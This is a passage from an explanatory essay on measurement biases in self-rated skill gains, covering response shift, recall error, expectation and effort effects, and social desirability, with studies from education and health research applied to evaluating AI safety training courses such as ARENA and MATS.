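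A stricter standard can't explain the untaught students' scores. These students knew no more than before, so a stricter standard should have lowered their posttest scores as much as their retrospective pretest scores. Instead, their posttest scores rose slightly and only their retrospective pretest scores fell. Nakonezny and Rodgers suspected that these students, who received bonus points for taking part, wanted to give the researchers a good result.

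Subtracting the untaught group's gain from the taught group's gives an estimated effect for the lectures of 1.13 points with the ordinary pretest and 0.99 with the retrospective one. Without that subtraction, the ordinary pretest would have given the smaller estimate and seemed to understate the effect.

Nakonezny and Rodgers nevertheless concluded that the retrospective gain was more accurate, because among taught students its correlation with the gain in test scores was 0.32, compared with 0.26 for the ordinary gain. Only the first correlation was significant. But they had randomly varied which pretests each student took, and only about 30 taught students had taken both the self-rating and the test at the start. They could calculate the ordinary correlation only for those students, but the retrospective one for about twice as many. With 30 people, a correlation can easily be off by 0.3,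 so the two results are practically the same. Among untaught students, the ordinary gain had the higher correlation, 0.27 compared with 0.04, but neither was significant.

Because the researchers varied the pretests, they could also check whether the first survey influences later answers, which matters if programs follow Howard's advice and collect all three ratings. They found little effect. But Sprangers and Hoogstraten (1989), in *Pretesting effects in retrospective pretest posttest designs*, had found a clear effect in a study of 37 hospital employees in communication training. The employees' later self-ratings depended on whether they had taken a pretest.

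### How large is the shift usually?

The size of the shift varies between studies. The 18-point shift that Rohs found is a fifth of the scale. The taught students in Texas shifted by about 3 percent of their scale, as did the managers on the four-day leadership course described earlier. The organization After School Matters, which runs out-of-school programs for high school students, compared the two pretests among its participants and found a statistically significant difference with negligible effect sizes. In a large enough group, even a trivial difference is statistically significant, so evaluators need to look at the size of a shift before deciding that it matters.

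In *Back to the future*, Hill (2020) regards the existence of response shift as undisputed but notes that it does not always occur. Its size is also hard to measure. Nimon and Allen report the objection that if people's standards have changed, the pretest and the retrospective pretest are on different scales, so subtracting one from the other is as questionable as subtracting the pretest from the posttest. They suggest asking participants whether their standard changed, and why.

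A large shift seems more likely when the subject is unfamiliar, the question is vague, or the course exposes people's weaknesses, as Rohs believed the group exercises did. Aiken and West (1990), in *Invalidity of True Experiments*, list a poor understanding of what one is rating among the causes of inaccurate pretests. Nakonezny and Rodgers cite earlier research in which shifts were smaller for ratings of knowledge and for scales with explicit labels, and they think their own labels helped keep the shift small.

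### Which AI safety courses are at risk?

None of these studies involved an AI safety program, so applying their findings to one is inference. All three conditions plausibly hold for a course like ARENA. Many participants come from other fields, the skill scale has labels only at its ends, and people quickly learn from the exercises what they can't do. Some ARENA participants have themselves raised the possibility that rising standards hid a real gain, though the 8.0 cohort's hindsight answers lean the other way.

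The risk is probably lower for subjects that participants know are new to them. Someone who has never trained an agent already knows that they are a beginner in reinforcement learning. The ARENA 8.0 cohort rated itself 3.0 in that subject before the course. Since the scale starts at 1, its retrospective average could be at most 2 points lower.

Ratings of confidence in designing evaluations seem more vulnerable to rising standards. Most applicants have used language models, and an evaluation can look easy to someone who hasn't tried to build a good one. The ARENA 7.0 cohort's confidence in designing one rose by 2.9 points. Correcting for a shift in standards of 3 percent of the scale would raise that gain to about 3.2, and correcting for a shift as large as the one Rohs found would raise it to 4.7. Ratings of research taste, which MATS used to ask for, may be vulnerable for the same reason,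 although MATS's more detailed scale probably limited the shift.

Rising standards should distort answers about specific tasks less than answers about whole fields. "Can you build a DQN agent that learns?" means much the same in the first week as in the last, at least to people who know what a DQN agent is, but a participant's idea of an expert in reinforcement learning can change a great deal in five weeks.

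Response shift could also distort decisions about teaching. Suppose one week of a course gives participants easy exercises and another shows them how often evaluations go wrong. The harder week might teach more but produce a smaller self-reported gain. An organizer who used these gains to decide which week to rewrite could rewrite the better one.

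## Do people remember themselves as worse than they were?

People may also give a low retrospective rating for a reason unrelated to rising standards. Someone who has just finished a course knows that courses are supposed to teach, and may conclude that they must have been worse before it. The psychologist Michael Ross described this kind of reasoning in a 1989 account of how people remember their own traits.

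Ross argued that people often infer what they used to be like instead of remembering it. They start from how they are now, which is easier to judge, and adjust backward according to whether they think they are likely to have changed. That judgment depends on what Ross called an implicit theory, an assumption about which traits stay the same and what makes them change. *How pleasant was your childhood?* (Winkielman and Schwarz, 2001) likewise describes answers about the past as a mixture of recall, current beliefs and rules of inference. In training, the relevant implicit theory is that the course probably improved the skill because it was meant to.

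If participants worked out their starting level only by assuming that the training had helped, a retrospective pretest would measure only their expectations. Suppose someone rates themselves 6 on the last day and assumes that a five-week course adds 3 points. They will put their starting level at 3, whether it was really 3 or 5, and the retrospective gain will be the 3 points they assumed.

In practice, people also remember something about how they were. A simple formula, which is an illustration and not part of Ross's account, combines the two:

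retrospective gain = (weight of memory × actual change) + (weight of assumption × assumed change)

The weights add up to 1. The table shows four imaginary participants who judge their present level correctly and give memory and assumption equal weight.

| Actual start | Actual end | Assumed change | Remembered start | Actual gain | Retrospective gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
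| 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The first participant learned nothing and reports a gain of 1 point. The third learned more than they expected, so the same assumption leads them to report a smaller gain than they made. People therefore remember themselves as worse than they were only if they expected more improvement than they got. The fourth participant might think research taste is inborn, assume that theirs hasn't changed, and so remember starting higher than they did. Ross thought that memory could be distorted by beliefs in stability as well as by beliefs in change.

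Expectations would also make courses look more alike than they are. The first and third participants differ by 4 points in what they learned but by only 2 in what they report, so a funder comparing their courses would underestimate the difference. The problem probably gets worse with time, because people rely more on assumptions as their memories fade. Nimon and colleagues note that a long or vaguely defined period can make retrospective ratings less accurate. An alumni survey a year after a program would be more prone to this problem than a form completed on the last day.

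### The study skills program

Michael Conway and Ross published the classic evidence for this bias in their 1984 paper *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had*. University students who wanted to improve their study skills rated those skills, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to a study skills program or its waiting list. When the program ended, both groups tried to recall their first ratings.

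Students who had taken the program remembered rating themselves lower than they really had, while students on the waiting list showed no systematic error. The program students also reported more improvement and expected better grades than the waiting-list students, but their actual grades were no better. Months later, the program students remembered their grades for that term as higher than they had been, and the waiting-list students did not make a comparable mistake.

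Without the waiting list, these results would be much harder to interpret. Signing up for help might lead people to see their old selves as hopeless, or people's memories of their own ratings might drift downward over time. Some people even improve markedly between registering for psychotherapy and starting it, according to *Subliminal Self-Help*, a chapter from the US National Academies. But both groups of students had signed up, and the same amount of time had passed for each. Since places were assigned at random, the difference in recall most likely came from taking the program.

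Ordinary forgetting also explains the results poorly, because the students in the program misremembered in ways that made it look more useful. They remembered their early skills as lower than they were and their later grades as higher.

The students did not get the better grades they expected, but that doesn't prove they learned nothing. Grades also depend on the course, the exam and what the student already knew. Someone who learns to take better notes might get the same grade with less work, or need another term before the habit improves their grades. A small study could also miss a modest improvement. With 30 students in each group, the margin of error for the difference in average grades would be about half a standard deviation.

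Conway and Ross's main finding holds even if the program did improve study skills. They compared what students remembered writing with what they had written, and found that the students in the program misremembered it. The grades matter for a different claim, that the improvement these students perceived was an illusion.

### Self-help tapes with the wrong labels

A study skills program teaches something, so it is hard to be sure that its participants haven't improved. Researchers avoided this problem by testing a product that almost certainly did nothing. In the 1980s, companies sold cassettes of music or ocean sounds that supposedly contained messages too faint to hear consciously, such as "I have high self-worth and high self-esteem." *Subliminal Self-Help* found no theoretical basis or experimental evidence for the claim that these tapes improve performance.

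*The Cargo Cult Science of Subliminal Persuasion* (Pratkanis, 1992) describes an experiment that Pratkanis ran with two colleagues. They advertised for volunteers interested in subliminal self-help tapes and gave them three measures of self-esteem and three of memory. Each volunteer then took home a tape labeled as improving either self-esteem or memory. The researchers had switched the labels on half of the tapes, so some volunteers who thought they had a memory tape were listening to a self-esteem tape, and vice versa. The volunteers listened every day for five weeks, the period the manufacturer recommended, and then took the tests again.

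The tapes had no appreciable effect on self-esteem or memory. Yet about half of the people whose tape was labeled "self-esteem" said their self-esteem had risen, and about half of those with a "memory" label said their memory had improved, whichever tape was inside.

Some people might have reported better self-esteem after five weeks whatever the label said. Deseret News' *Inaudible subliminal tapes bring intangible results, study says* reports that people with self-esteem tapes were almost three times as likely as people with memory tapes to say that the tape had improved their self-esteem. If about half of the first group said this, about a sixth of the second group did. The label would then account for the difference, or roughly a third of the people who saw it.

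Two repetitions with different tapes gave similar results. *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes* (Greenwald, Spangenberg and colleagues, 1991) reports all three experiments, which involved 237 people. Neither kind of tape had its advertised effect, but more than a third of the listeners believed they had improved in the area named on the label. Neither the listeners nor the staff who dealt with them knew who had which tape, so the staff could not have hinted at the expected answer.

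Greenwald and colleagues also found that memory and self-esteem scores rose in all groups, regardless of tape or label. They interpreted this as a general placebo effect. Practice could also have raised at least the memory scores, since people took those tests twice and there was no group without a tape for comparison.

*Subliminal Messages for Increasing Self-Esteem* describes an experiment that did include a waiting group. Self-esteem ratings rose even among people whose tape contained only music but who believed it held hidden messages. Ratings in the waiting group did not rise. Filling in the questionnaire twice did not raise ratings by itself, so the rise apparently came from believing in the treatment.

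That result is a warning for programs that use an ordinary pretest. ARENA's participants rate themselves before the first day, so what they later believe about the course can't change their baseline, but it can still affect their final ratings. If they assume that a week on interpretability must have made them better at it, they may rate themselves higher at the end even if their memory of their starting level hasn't changed.

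The effect is unlikely to be the same size in AI safety courses. The volunteers found subliminal tapes appealing, and few people have a clear daily measure of their memory or self-esteem. Course participants get more feedback, at least on tasks such as building a DQN agent. Expectations probably matter more for research taste or designing evaluations than for such tasks.

### When a program costs a lot of effort

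People who have given up weeks of their time have a motive to find that a program helped, which psychologists call effort justification. Someone who leaves a job for a five-week course and learns little can either admit that the decision was a mistake or find some benefit. An easy way to find one is to decide that they were worse at the start than they had thought, because they then seem to have improved even if they don't overrate their present skill.

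*Subliminal Self-Help* suggests that buyers praise the tapes partly because, after weeks of daily listening, many would be reluctant to admit that they had wasted their time and money, so they would look for some change in their lives. The chapter cites Conway and Ross in support. Their program students had put in time that the waiting-list students had not, so effort could explain the distorted memories as well as expectation could.

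The two explanations make different predictions. An implicit theory of change requires no motive, only a belief that such programs work, so it should operate even if the program was free and easy. Effort justification should be strongest when a program took a lot of money or effort and seemed to deliver little. The implicit theory explains the tape results better. The daily listening was the same under both labels, so effort could at most explain why people wanted to report some improvement, not why those with a memory label thought their memory in particular had improved.

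Nobody has measured effort justification in an AI safety program. It probably varies between programs, since MATS pays its fellows, which gives them another reason for having come, while TARA participants give up 14 Saturdays. It would be hard to detect in survey data because people who work harder usually learn more, so effort would correlate with reported gains even if everyone reported accurately. To isolate it, an evaluator would have to vary what participants give up while keeping the teaching the same.

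Under either explanation, participants can sincerely believe they improved when they didn't, which makes these biases different from a wish to please the organizers.

### Recalling a rating and re-judging a skill

Conway and Ross's result is weaker evidence against the retrospective pretest than it first appears, because their students had a different task. They had to recall an earlier rating, which could be checked against the original. In a retrospective pretest, participants make a new judgment of their starting level. A participant who wrote 5 on the first day and now believes 2 would have been right should answer "5" when asked to recall the rating and "2" on the retrospective pretest, and both answers can be correct.

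When the retrospective average is below the pretest average, evaluators can't assume that participants misremembered. Howard's helping-skills students, for example, remembered their original ratings but had changed their minds about them.

The table shows what people had to do in the main studies.

| Study | Task | Could a record or test contradict the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Conway and Ross | Recall the first rating | Yes, the rating on file |
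| Howard's helping-skills course | Re-judge the earlier skill, then separately recall the first rating | Yes, for the recalled rating |
| Sprangers and Hoogstraten | Re-judge the earlier skill with the posttest answers in view | Not from the ratings alone |
| Nimon and colleagues | Re-judge the earlier skill | Partly, by a skills test taken before the course |
| Self-help tapes | Say whether the tape had worked | Yes, the memory and self-esteem tests |

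Nimon and colleagues made the distinction explicit by telling managers who had taken a pretest not to recall their earlier answers and not to worry about whether their new ratings matched them.

Re-judgment is also open to the bias Ross described, which can affect any question about a past self and may be stronger when people have no particular number to remember. Howard's instructions could even encourage it. To get participants to use one standard for both ratings, he had them rate their present skill on each item and then their earlier skill in relation to that answer. But Ross thought that working backward from the present in this way caused errors in recall. Nimon and colleagues make a similar point about forms that put the two ratings side by side, which draw attention to the contrast between them.

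The untaught groups in two studies also suggest that re-judgment is more prone to error than recall. Conway and Ross's waiting-list students showed no systematic bias when they recalled their earlier ratings. Nakonezny and Rodgers's untaught students re-judged their initial knowledge and rated it lower than they had at the start, even though they had learned nothing since. The studies differed in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

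People may also confuse recalling an old rating with reassessing it. Some of Conway and Ross's program students might have come to see their first ratings as too generous and let that opinion influence what they recalled. If so, part of their error came from a change of standard. Howard's students may have found it easier to recall their old ratings because they had just recorded their new opinion separately.

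A program that wants to use a retrospective pretest could follow Howard and ask participants both to recall their original rating and to rate their earlier skill again. Suppose a participant wrote 5 at the start. If they recall the 5 but now rate their earlier skill as 2, they have knowingly revised it. If they recall a 2, their memory is wrong, and their retrospective rating deserves less trust. Even a knowing revision may be mistaken, since a participant may reason that they must have started lower because the course was so good. An objective test on the first day would give the evaluator a firmer basis for checking the revised rating.

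ARENA's hindsight question also requires participants to re-judge their first ratings. Those who say they overestimated themselves may have discovered how much they didn't know, or they may be assuming that five weeks of hard work must have taught them a lot. If that assumption had dominated the 8.0 cohort's answers, many participants should have said their first ratings were too high, but only two did.

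TARA's question about motivation is more vulnerable to faulty memory because there was no earlier rating to compare with the answers. Participants who said they were more motivated may well be right, but someone who had spent 14 Saturdays on AI safety could easily infer that their motivation had grown without remembering how motivated they were in the first week.

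## Can the two distortions be told apart?

Rising standards and faulty memory can both lead participants to rate their earlier skill lower on the last day than they did on the first. Norman (2003), in *Hi! How are you?*, compared the two as explanations of how patients judge changes in their health, and showed that they lead to opposite predictions about which judgments are valid. If people's standards change, the retrospective pretest is the better baseline, because people apply the same standard to it and the posttest. If people infer their past from an implicit theory of change, the ordinary pretest is better, because they completed it before there was any change to explain.

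### A model of the three ratings

A simple model shows why the ratings alone can't settle the matter. Suppose that a rating depends on a person's skill, the strictness of their standard and their reporting bias, which is any tendency to write down a higher or lower number than they believe. All three are in points on the rating scale:

rating = skill − strictness + reporting bias

In a retrospective pretest, people judge their earlier skill by the standard they hold at the end, and they have to remember what that skill was:

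retrospective pretest = earlier skill − strictness at the end + reporting bias + recall error

The recall error is negative if people remember themselves as less skilled than they were. Subtracting each baseline from the posttest gives the two gains:

- ordinary gain = true gain − increase in strictness + (bias in posttest − bias in pretest)
- retrospective gain = true gain − recall error + (bias in posttest − bias in retrospective pretest)

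Each gain avoids one distortion and is exposed to the other. The standard cancels out of the retrospective gain, and memory never enters the ordinary gain. If there is no reporting bias, the gap between the two baselines is:

pretest − retrospective pretest = increase in strictness − recall error

Evaluators often report this gap as the size of the response shift, but it is a mixture of both distortions.

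For example, suppose a participant's skill rises from 4 to 6 and their standard becomes 1 point stricter. They also remember their starting skill as 1 point lower than it was (a recall error of −1), and they have no reporting bias. They rate themselves 4 before the course and 5 after it (6 − 1). Looking back, they rate their starting level 2 (4 − 1 − 1). The ordinary gain is 1 (5 − 4) and the retrospective gain is 3 (5 − 2), but the true gain is 2. Half of the 2-point gap between the baselines comes from the stricter standard and half from the recall error.

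An evaluator who saw only the ratings 4, 5 and 2 couldn't tell the two distortions apart. Someone with a true gain of 1, an unchanged standard and a recall error of −2 would give these ratings, and so would someone with a true gain of 3, a standard 2 points stricter and a perfect memory. Norman contrasted these two pure cases, but any number of mixtures would produce the same ratings.

Treating the two gains as a lower and an upper limit, or averaging them, works in the example only because the two errors are the same size and push the gains in opposite directions. In the table, the true gain is always 2, from 4 to 6.

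| Change in strictness | Recall error | Bias in posttest | Three ratings (before, after, retrospective) | Ordinary gain | Retrospective gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 4, 5, 2 | 1 | 3 |
| +1 | +1 | 0 | 4, 5, 4 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 4, 7, 4 | 3 | 3 |
| +1 | −1 | +2 | 4, 7, 2 | 3 | 5 |

In the second row, both gains are too small, which could happen if a participant's standard rises but they believe the skill is inborn. In the third, both are too large, perhaps because the participant arrived comparing themselves with famous researchers and left comparing themselves with their classmates. In the fourth, the participant adds 2 points to the posttest out of enthusiasm, which inflates both gains.

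The second and third participants also give the same starting level on both occasions. An evaluator would see no gap between the baselines and might conclude that the ratings were sound, even though two distortions had canceled each other out.

### Three forms of response shift

Health researchers have studied this problem more than anyone else, partly because some patients with a life-threatening disease report a stable or even improving quality of life. That is hard to explain if the ratings mean the same thing throughout. Researchers commonly distinguish three forms of response shift. The patient examples in the table come from *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021), and the trainee examples are imaginary.

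| Form | What changes | Patient | Trainee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | The internal standard | After the extreme pain of renal colic, someone rates their unchanged back pain 3 instead of 5 | After reading an expert's code, someone rates their unchanged programming skill 4 instead of 6 |
| Reprioritization | The importance of each part | After a car crash, relationships matter more to someone's quality of life than physical ability | Someone decides that research skill depends more on choosing good experiments than on coding quickly |
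| Reconceptualization | The meaning of the thing rated | After depression, someone counts exhaustion as part of mental health | Someone starts to count checking for leaked test questions as part of designing an evaluation |

The model above describes only recalibration well. In the other two forms, people are no longer rating quite the same thing, and their ratings could move either way. For example, a participant who codes slowly but chooses experiments well would rate their research skill higher after deciding that choosing experiments matters more than coding quickly.

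Vanier and colleagues treat the three forms as possible causes of response shift. They define the shift itself by its result, a change in people's scores that is "not fully explained by target change," meaning change in what the questionnaire is supposed to measure. In the worked example, the target change is 2 points and the observed change is 1, which leaves a discrepancy of 1 point to explain.

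However, a discrepancy doesn't prove that the meaning of a rating has changed. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of patients who rate their most acute pain lower at follow-up although their pain in general has hardly changed. They may have grown used to pain, which would be a response shift. Or they may have taken painkillers that work only on acute pain, in which case the lower rating is correct.

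### How large are the effects among patients?

Sawatzky, Verdam and colleagues (2024), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, combined 171 studies that had tested for response shift in 5,597 cases, such as a particular scale in a particular group of patients. They estimated that the average probability of finding response shift in a given case was 20 percent. Where they could calculate an effect size, the average was 0.30 (95 percent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.34). For studies that followed patients for more than a year, it was 0.45.

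If ratings on a 10-point skill scale had a standard deviation of 2, an effect size of 0.30 would equal 0.6 points. That is small compared with ARENA's gains of about 3 points, but it would be 31 to 48 percent of the 1.25 to 1.93 point gains that MATS reported in 2023–24. This estimate is rough because it applies a result from patients to trainees.

The average also doesn't show which way ratings shifted. Sawatzky and colleagues ignored the sign of each effect because patients were expected to improve in some studies and get worse in others. Ignoring the sign makes chance differences look like shifts. In a study of 50 people with no real shift, random error alone would produce an effect size of about 0.1 on average.

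More importantly, about five-sixths of the effect sizes came from the then-test, so they include recall error. The untaught students in Texas, described earlier, lowered their retrospective ratings by an effect size of 0.39, more than the average among patients, even though no lectures had given them a stricter standard.

Whether researchers found a response shift depended heavily on the method they used. The probability was 30 percent with the then-test and 14 percent with latent-variable methods, which are statistical models of how answers to related questions vary together. If patients' fatigue ratings fall while their answers to related questions stay the same, researchers can use such a model to attribute the fall to a change in what the fatigue question means to the patients. Patients' age, sex, illness and treatment did not explain why some studies found a shift and others didn't.

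Sawatzky and colleagues suggest that then-test studies may produce more false positives because they usually test each scale separately. Sébille and colleagues point out that latent-variable models rely on the assumption that the shift affects only a minority of the questions. If a course made participants stricter about every skill on the survey, the stricter standard would appear in the results as a decline in skill. The models also need far more people than the 26 who finished ARENA 8.0.

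### Does the choice of baseline change the conclusion?

Adjusting for a response shift can change a study's conclusions, though it doesn't always. Verdam, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of response shift on change in patient-reported outcomes*, had enough information to judge this for 89 studies. In 61 of them, the adjustment changed the statistical significance of at least one result, the category of its size (such as small or medium), or a decision based on it.

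Adjusting changed a conclusion in 56 of 71 then-test studies but in only 5 of 17 studies that used structural equation modeling, the most common latent-variable method. Of 158 individual results that changed in size, 115 became larger.

In a then-test study, "adjusting for response shift" means replacing the pretest with the retrospective pretest. Recall error could therefore explain the larger gains just as well as rising standards could, so they don't prove that ordinary ratings usually hide real improvement.

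Verdam and colleagues found that decisions rarely changed, doing so for 12 of 502 results, but some of those decisions were important. On one questionnaire in a study of 74 people who had a knee replaced, the operation met a cost-effectiveness threshold only when the researchers used the retrospective baseline. A funder comparing a training program's cost with its self-reported gains could face the same problem, and couldn't tell from the ratings which baseline to use.

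The difference was nearly always consistent in another group of knee patients. In *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, Marmura, Getgood and Bryant (2026) followed 171 people having a torn knee ligament reconstructed. One and two years after surgery, the patients rated their knee's current condition and its condition before surgery. The retrospective baseline gave a significantly larger improvement, by 3 to 18 points on scales from 0 to 100, on every score at both follow-ups except one score at one follow-up.

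Marmura and colleagues call this difference recalibration, but patients were remembering a knee from one or two years before, so faulty memory could also explain it. They also report that three-quarters of patients shifted by at least 10 points on at least one score, but many of these shifts could be due to chance. In planning the study, they assumed that a person's score would typically vary by about 10 points between occasions. With that much variation, nearly half of patients would differ by more than 10 points on any given score by chance alone. Chance is a much weaker explanation for the average shifts, because random errors in individual scores tend to cancel out across a group.

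### What the then-test assumes

The then-test can isolate a change in standards only under certain conditions. Sébille and colleagues list three:

- People use the same standard for the posttest and the then-test.
- They accurately recall how they were at the start.
- Most of them shift in the same direction.

The last condition matters because researchers usually look at averages. If half of a cohort becomes 2 points stricter and the other half 2 points more lenient, the average shift is zero even though everyone's ordinary gain is wrong by 2 points.

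Even a clear average shift has several possible explanations. Sébille and colleagues name recall bias, implicit theories of change, effort justification and social desirability. They compared 11 methods of studying response shift and found that none was best overall. *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods*, a follow-up to their review, repeats the warning that researchers can't take the results of any of these methods at face value.

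The direction of the shift doesn't identify its cause either. *A systematic review of the use of the then-test* (McCurdy-Franks, McCarvell and colleagues) examined 16 studies of people with cancer. In a study of 3,161 men with prostate cancer, patients remembered their quality of life before treatment as better than they had rated it at the time. In a study of 37 children with cancer, the children and their parents gave lower ratings in retrospect than they had at the time.

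McCurdy-Franks and colleagues describe differences in both directions as confirming a response shift, but errors in memory could also explain a difference in either direction. The men with prostate cancer might rate their earlier health higher because treatment showed them how bad symptoms can get, or because they assumed that treatment had made them worse. The review advises caution with the then-test and notes that most of the studies acknowledged recall bias as a possible limitation.

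### How patients answer the question

Researchers can test the then-test's assumptions by asking people to think aloud while they answer. Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues did this with 24 cancer patients in Amsterdam (*Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, 2016). Before radiotherapy, the patients answered seven questions on subjects such as pain, worry and overall quality of life. About six weeks later, on the last day of treatment, they answered the same questions twice more, first about the present and then about the earlier period.

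The researchers counted 83 cases in which a patient's standard of comparison differed between the posttest and the then-test, and 70 in which it differed between the pretest and the posttest. Patients answered the posttest and then-test in one sitting, so their standards should have differed less between those two. A 59-year-old woman rated her current quality of life 3 out of 7, comparing it with her life before cancer, then rated her earlier quality of life 7, comparing it with how she felt now. A 78-year-old man rated his earlier health 5 because he had just rated his present health 5 and decided to stick with that number.

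In the model, the standard cancels out of the retrospective gain only if people use the same one for both ratings. If a participant judges their past self by a standard 1 point stricter than the one they apply to themselves now, their retrospective gain will be 1 point too large even if their memory is perfect.

The patients' descriptions of the past were inconsistent too. In 102 of 162 answers, they changed the period they had referred to at the pretest, their description of it, or both. Some patients seemed to reconstruct their earlier state from their present one, as Ross's account predicts.

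Taminiau-Bloem and colleagues concluded that switching to a retrospective pretest may replace one set of biases with another. But they interviewed only 24 people, and they counted how often the reasoning changed, not how much the change affected the score. They acknowledge that the woman who compared her past with her present was arguably doing what a then-test requires. Patients had often ignored the one-week period the questions specified even at the pretest, so using a different period at the then-test wasn't always a failure of memory.

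Some of these problems should be milder in training programs. "Before treatment" might mean before the diagnosis, before an earlier operation or the week before radiotherapy, whereas "before the first day of the course" is fairly clear. Participants may still use different standards for the two ratings, especially for a broad skill such as research taste.

### Asking people what they answered before

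Two teams of health researchers tried to separate the distortions by giving patients a recall test as well as the posttest and the then-test. The recall test asks patients what they answered the first time. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* (McPhail and Haines, 2010) illustrates the idea with an imaginary patient, Bill, who rates his current health 5 out of 10. He now thinks it was 9 six months ago and remembers rating it 6 at the time, but his file shows that he rated it 3.

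Bill improved by 2 points if his doctor compares his current rating with the earlier one on file, but got worse by 4 if the doctor compares it with how Bill now rates his past condition. McPhail and Haines propose correcting the second figure for his faulty memory. He remembers his earlier rating as 3 points higher than it was, so the corrected change is −4 + 3 = −1.

They applied this correction to 101 older patients in an Australian hospital, comparing ratings from admission and discharge. Haagsma, Spronk and colleagues (2020), in *Conventional and retrospective change in health-related quality of life of trauma patients*, gave the same set of questions to 550 injured people in the Netherlands, one week and three months after their injuries. Both teams used a health index where 0 is death and 1 is full health.

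| Average score | McPhail and Haines | Haagsma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 0.368 | 0.482 |
| What patients remembered answering | 0.231 | 0.462 |
| Retrospective rating of the same period | 0.215 | 0.419 |
| Later rating | 0.656 | 0.735 |
| Ordinary gain | 0.287 | 0.254 |
| Retrospective gain | 0.441 | 0.316 |

The two teams reached opposite conclusions. McPhail and Haines attributed much of the difference between the gains to recall bias. Their patients remembered their first answers as 0.137 lower than they were, which is about 90 percent of the gap between the two baselines. Haagsma and colleagues found a recall bias of only 0.020 and concluded that response shift contributed more, at 0.063. That comparison overstates response shift, because the 0.063 is the whole gap between the baselines, including any recall error. Subtracting the 0.020 leaves 0.043, about two-thirds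 of the gap.

The most striking result from the Australian study is also the weakest. Before the correction, the agreement between patients' ordinary and retrospective gains was 0.34, where 1 is perfect. Afterward it was 0.98, which seems to show that faulty memory explained nearly everything. But rearranging the correction gives:

corrected gain = ordinary gain + (remembered answer − retrospective rating)

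If patients give the same answer to both questions about the past, the term in brackets is zero and the corrected gain automatically equals the ordinary gain. The averages for the two questions were 0.231 and 0.215, so high agreement was almost inevitable. Patients may have remembered badly or not noticed that the questions were different. Haagsma and colleagues, who used postal questionnaires, acknowledge that they couldn't check whether people understood the difference.

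Another problem with the recall test is that it measures how well participants remember the number they wrote, while the recall error in the model concerns how well they remember their earlier skill. A participant might remember writing 4 and still be mistaken about what they could do at the time, so a program can't use the answers to calculate the true gain.

### What an outside measure adds

Health researchers face a harder problem than evaluators of training programs. Vanier and colleagues explain that self-reports have no external standard of known accuracy, so each respondent serves as their own standard. A doctor can measure blood pressure or how far someone can walk, but neither is quality of life, and a patient who can walk less may truly be happier. Some studies aim to learn how patients themselves think they have changed. Taminiau-Bloem and colleagues recommend retrospective ratings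 for that purpose, although they criticize the then-test. Norman likewise suggested that considering what an assessment is for might resolve part of the disagreement.

Evaluators usually want to know what participants can do, and they can test that. Suppose the participant in the worked example went from 4 to 6 on an objective test. The evaluator can then see that the ordinary gain was 1 point too small and the retrospective gain 1 point too large. If there was no reporting bias, the evaluator can also work out that the participant's standard became 1 point stricter and that the recall error was −1.

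The evaluator first has to put the test and the ratings in the same units. A rise from 40 to 60 percent on a test doesn't obviously correspond to a rise of 2 points on a scale from beginner to expert. The comparison would be easier if participants estimated how many of ten described tasks they could complete, and then tried them.

Even then, the test can show how wrong a self-reported gain is without showing why. An ordinary gain that is 1 point too small might come from a standard that became 1 point stricter, or from one that became 3 points stricter while participants added 2 points to their final ratings to please the organizers. A funder deciding whether a program works may not need to know the cause, but an organizer trying to write a better survey does. Clearer descriptions of each skill level might steady participants' standards but wouldn't stop them from inflating their ratings.

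For some skills, skill and standard are also harder to separate than the model implies. Someone who learns why most evaluations are unreliable has a stricter standard, and that standard is part of being good at designing evaluations. A test of what participants learned would need to check whether they can find the flaws in someone else's evaluation, as well as whether they can produce a working one.

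## Do participants say what organizers want to hear?

Participants may judge their own skill correctly but still report a different rating. One likely reason is social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make oneself look good or that please whoever reads them. These two motives affect different ratings. People who agree with almost any survey statement, and people who don't answer at all, can affect the results in similar ways.

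| The participant | Pretest | Posttest | Retrospective pretest | Effect on the average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to look skilled | Up | Up | Up or down | The ordinary gain is too small if the motive is stronger at the start, and too large if it is stronger at the end |
| Wants to please the organizers | Little change | Up | Down | Both gains are too large, especially the retrospective one |
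| Agrees by habit | Up | Up | Up | Mostly cancels out |
| Doesn't answer the final survey | Recorded | Missing | Missing | Too large if people who learned little are the ones who don't answer |

Nimon and colleagues explain that people who think improvement will please the program's leader may lower their account of how they started and raise their final rating, both of which inflate the retrospective gain. The students in Texas, who lowered their retrospective ratings although they had been taught nothing, fit this pattern.

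The evaluator Theodore Lamb calls this a version of the "good subject effect," in which people work out what a researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. In a workshop, participants claim to have learned something to make the leaders look good. But when Lamb's team tried both kinds of pretest in several professional development workshops, the results hardly differed. Those participants can't have lowered their past ratings much to please anyone, though they may have raised their final ones.

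The habit of agreeing matters most for questions that a program asks only once. If someone rates their agreement with every statement one point too high, the extra point disappears when the evaluator subtracts the first answer from the last. ARENA 8.0 participants gave an average of 8.6 out of 10 when asked whether the course had left them in a stronger position to work in technical AI safety, but the evaluator had no earlier answer to subtract from that score.

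Studies of college students disagree about how much social desirability affects self-reported gains. *Measuring how college affects students* (Bowman and Hill, 2011) concluded that social desirability and a general tendency to report gains appear to strongly influence what first-year students say they have gained. *Investigating Social Desirability Bias in Student Self-Report Surveys* (Miller, 2012) found that most scores on a large American student survey had no significant relationship with scores on a short social desirability scale. These findings could both be right, because a correlation like Miller's can't detect a bias that everyone shares equally.

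### Questions with an obvious right answer

Hill and Betz (2005), in *Revisiting the Retrospective Pretest*, compared ordinary and retrospective pretests from 100 participants in a family program at 15 sites. The gap between the two pretests was larger on items that asked parents to endorse behavior people generally approve of in a parent.

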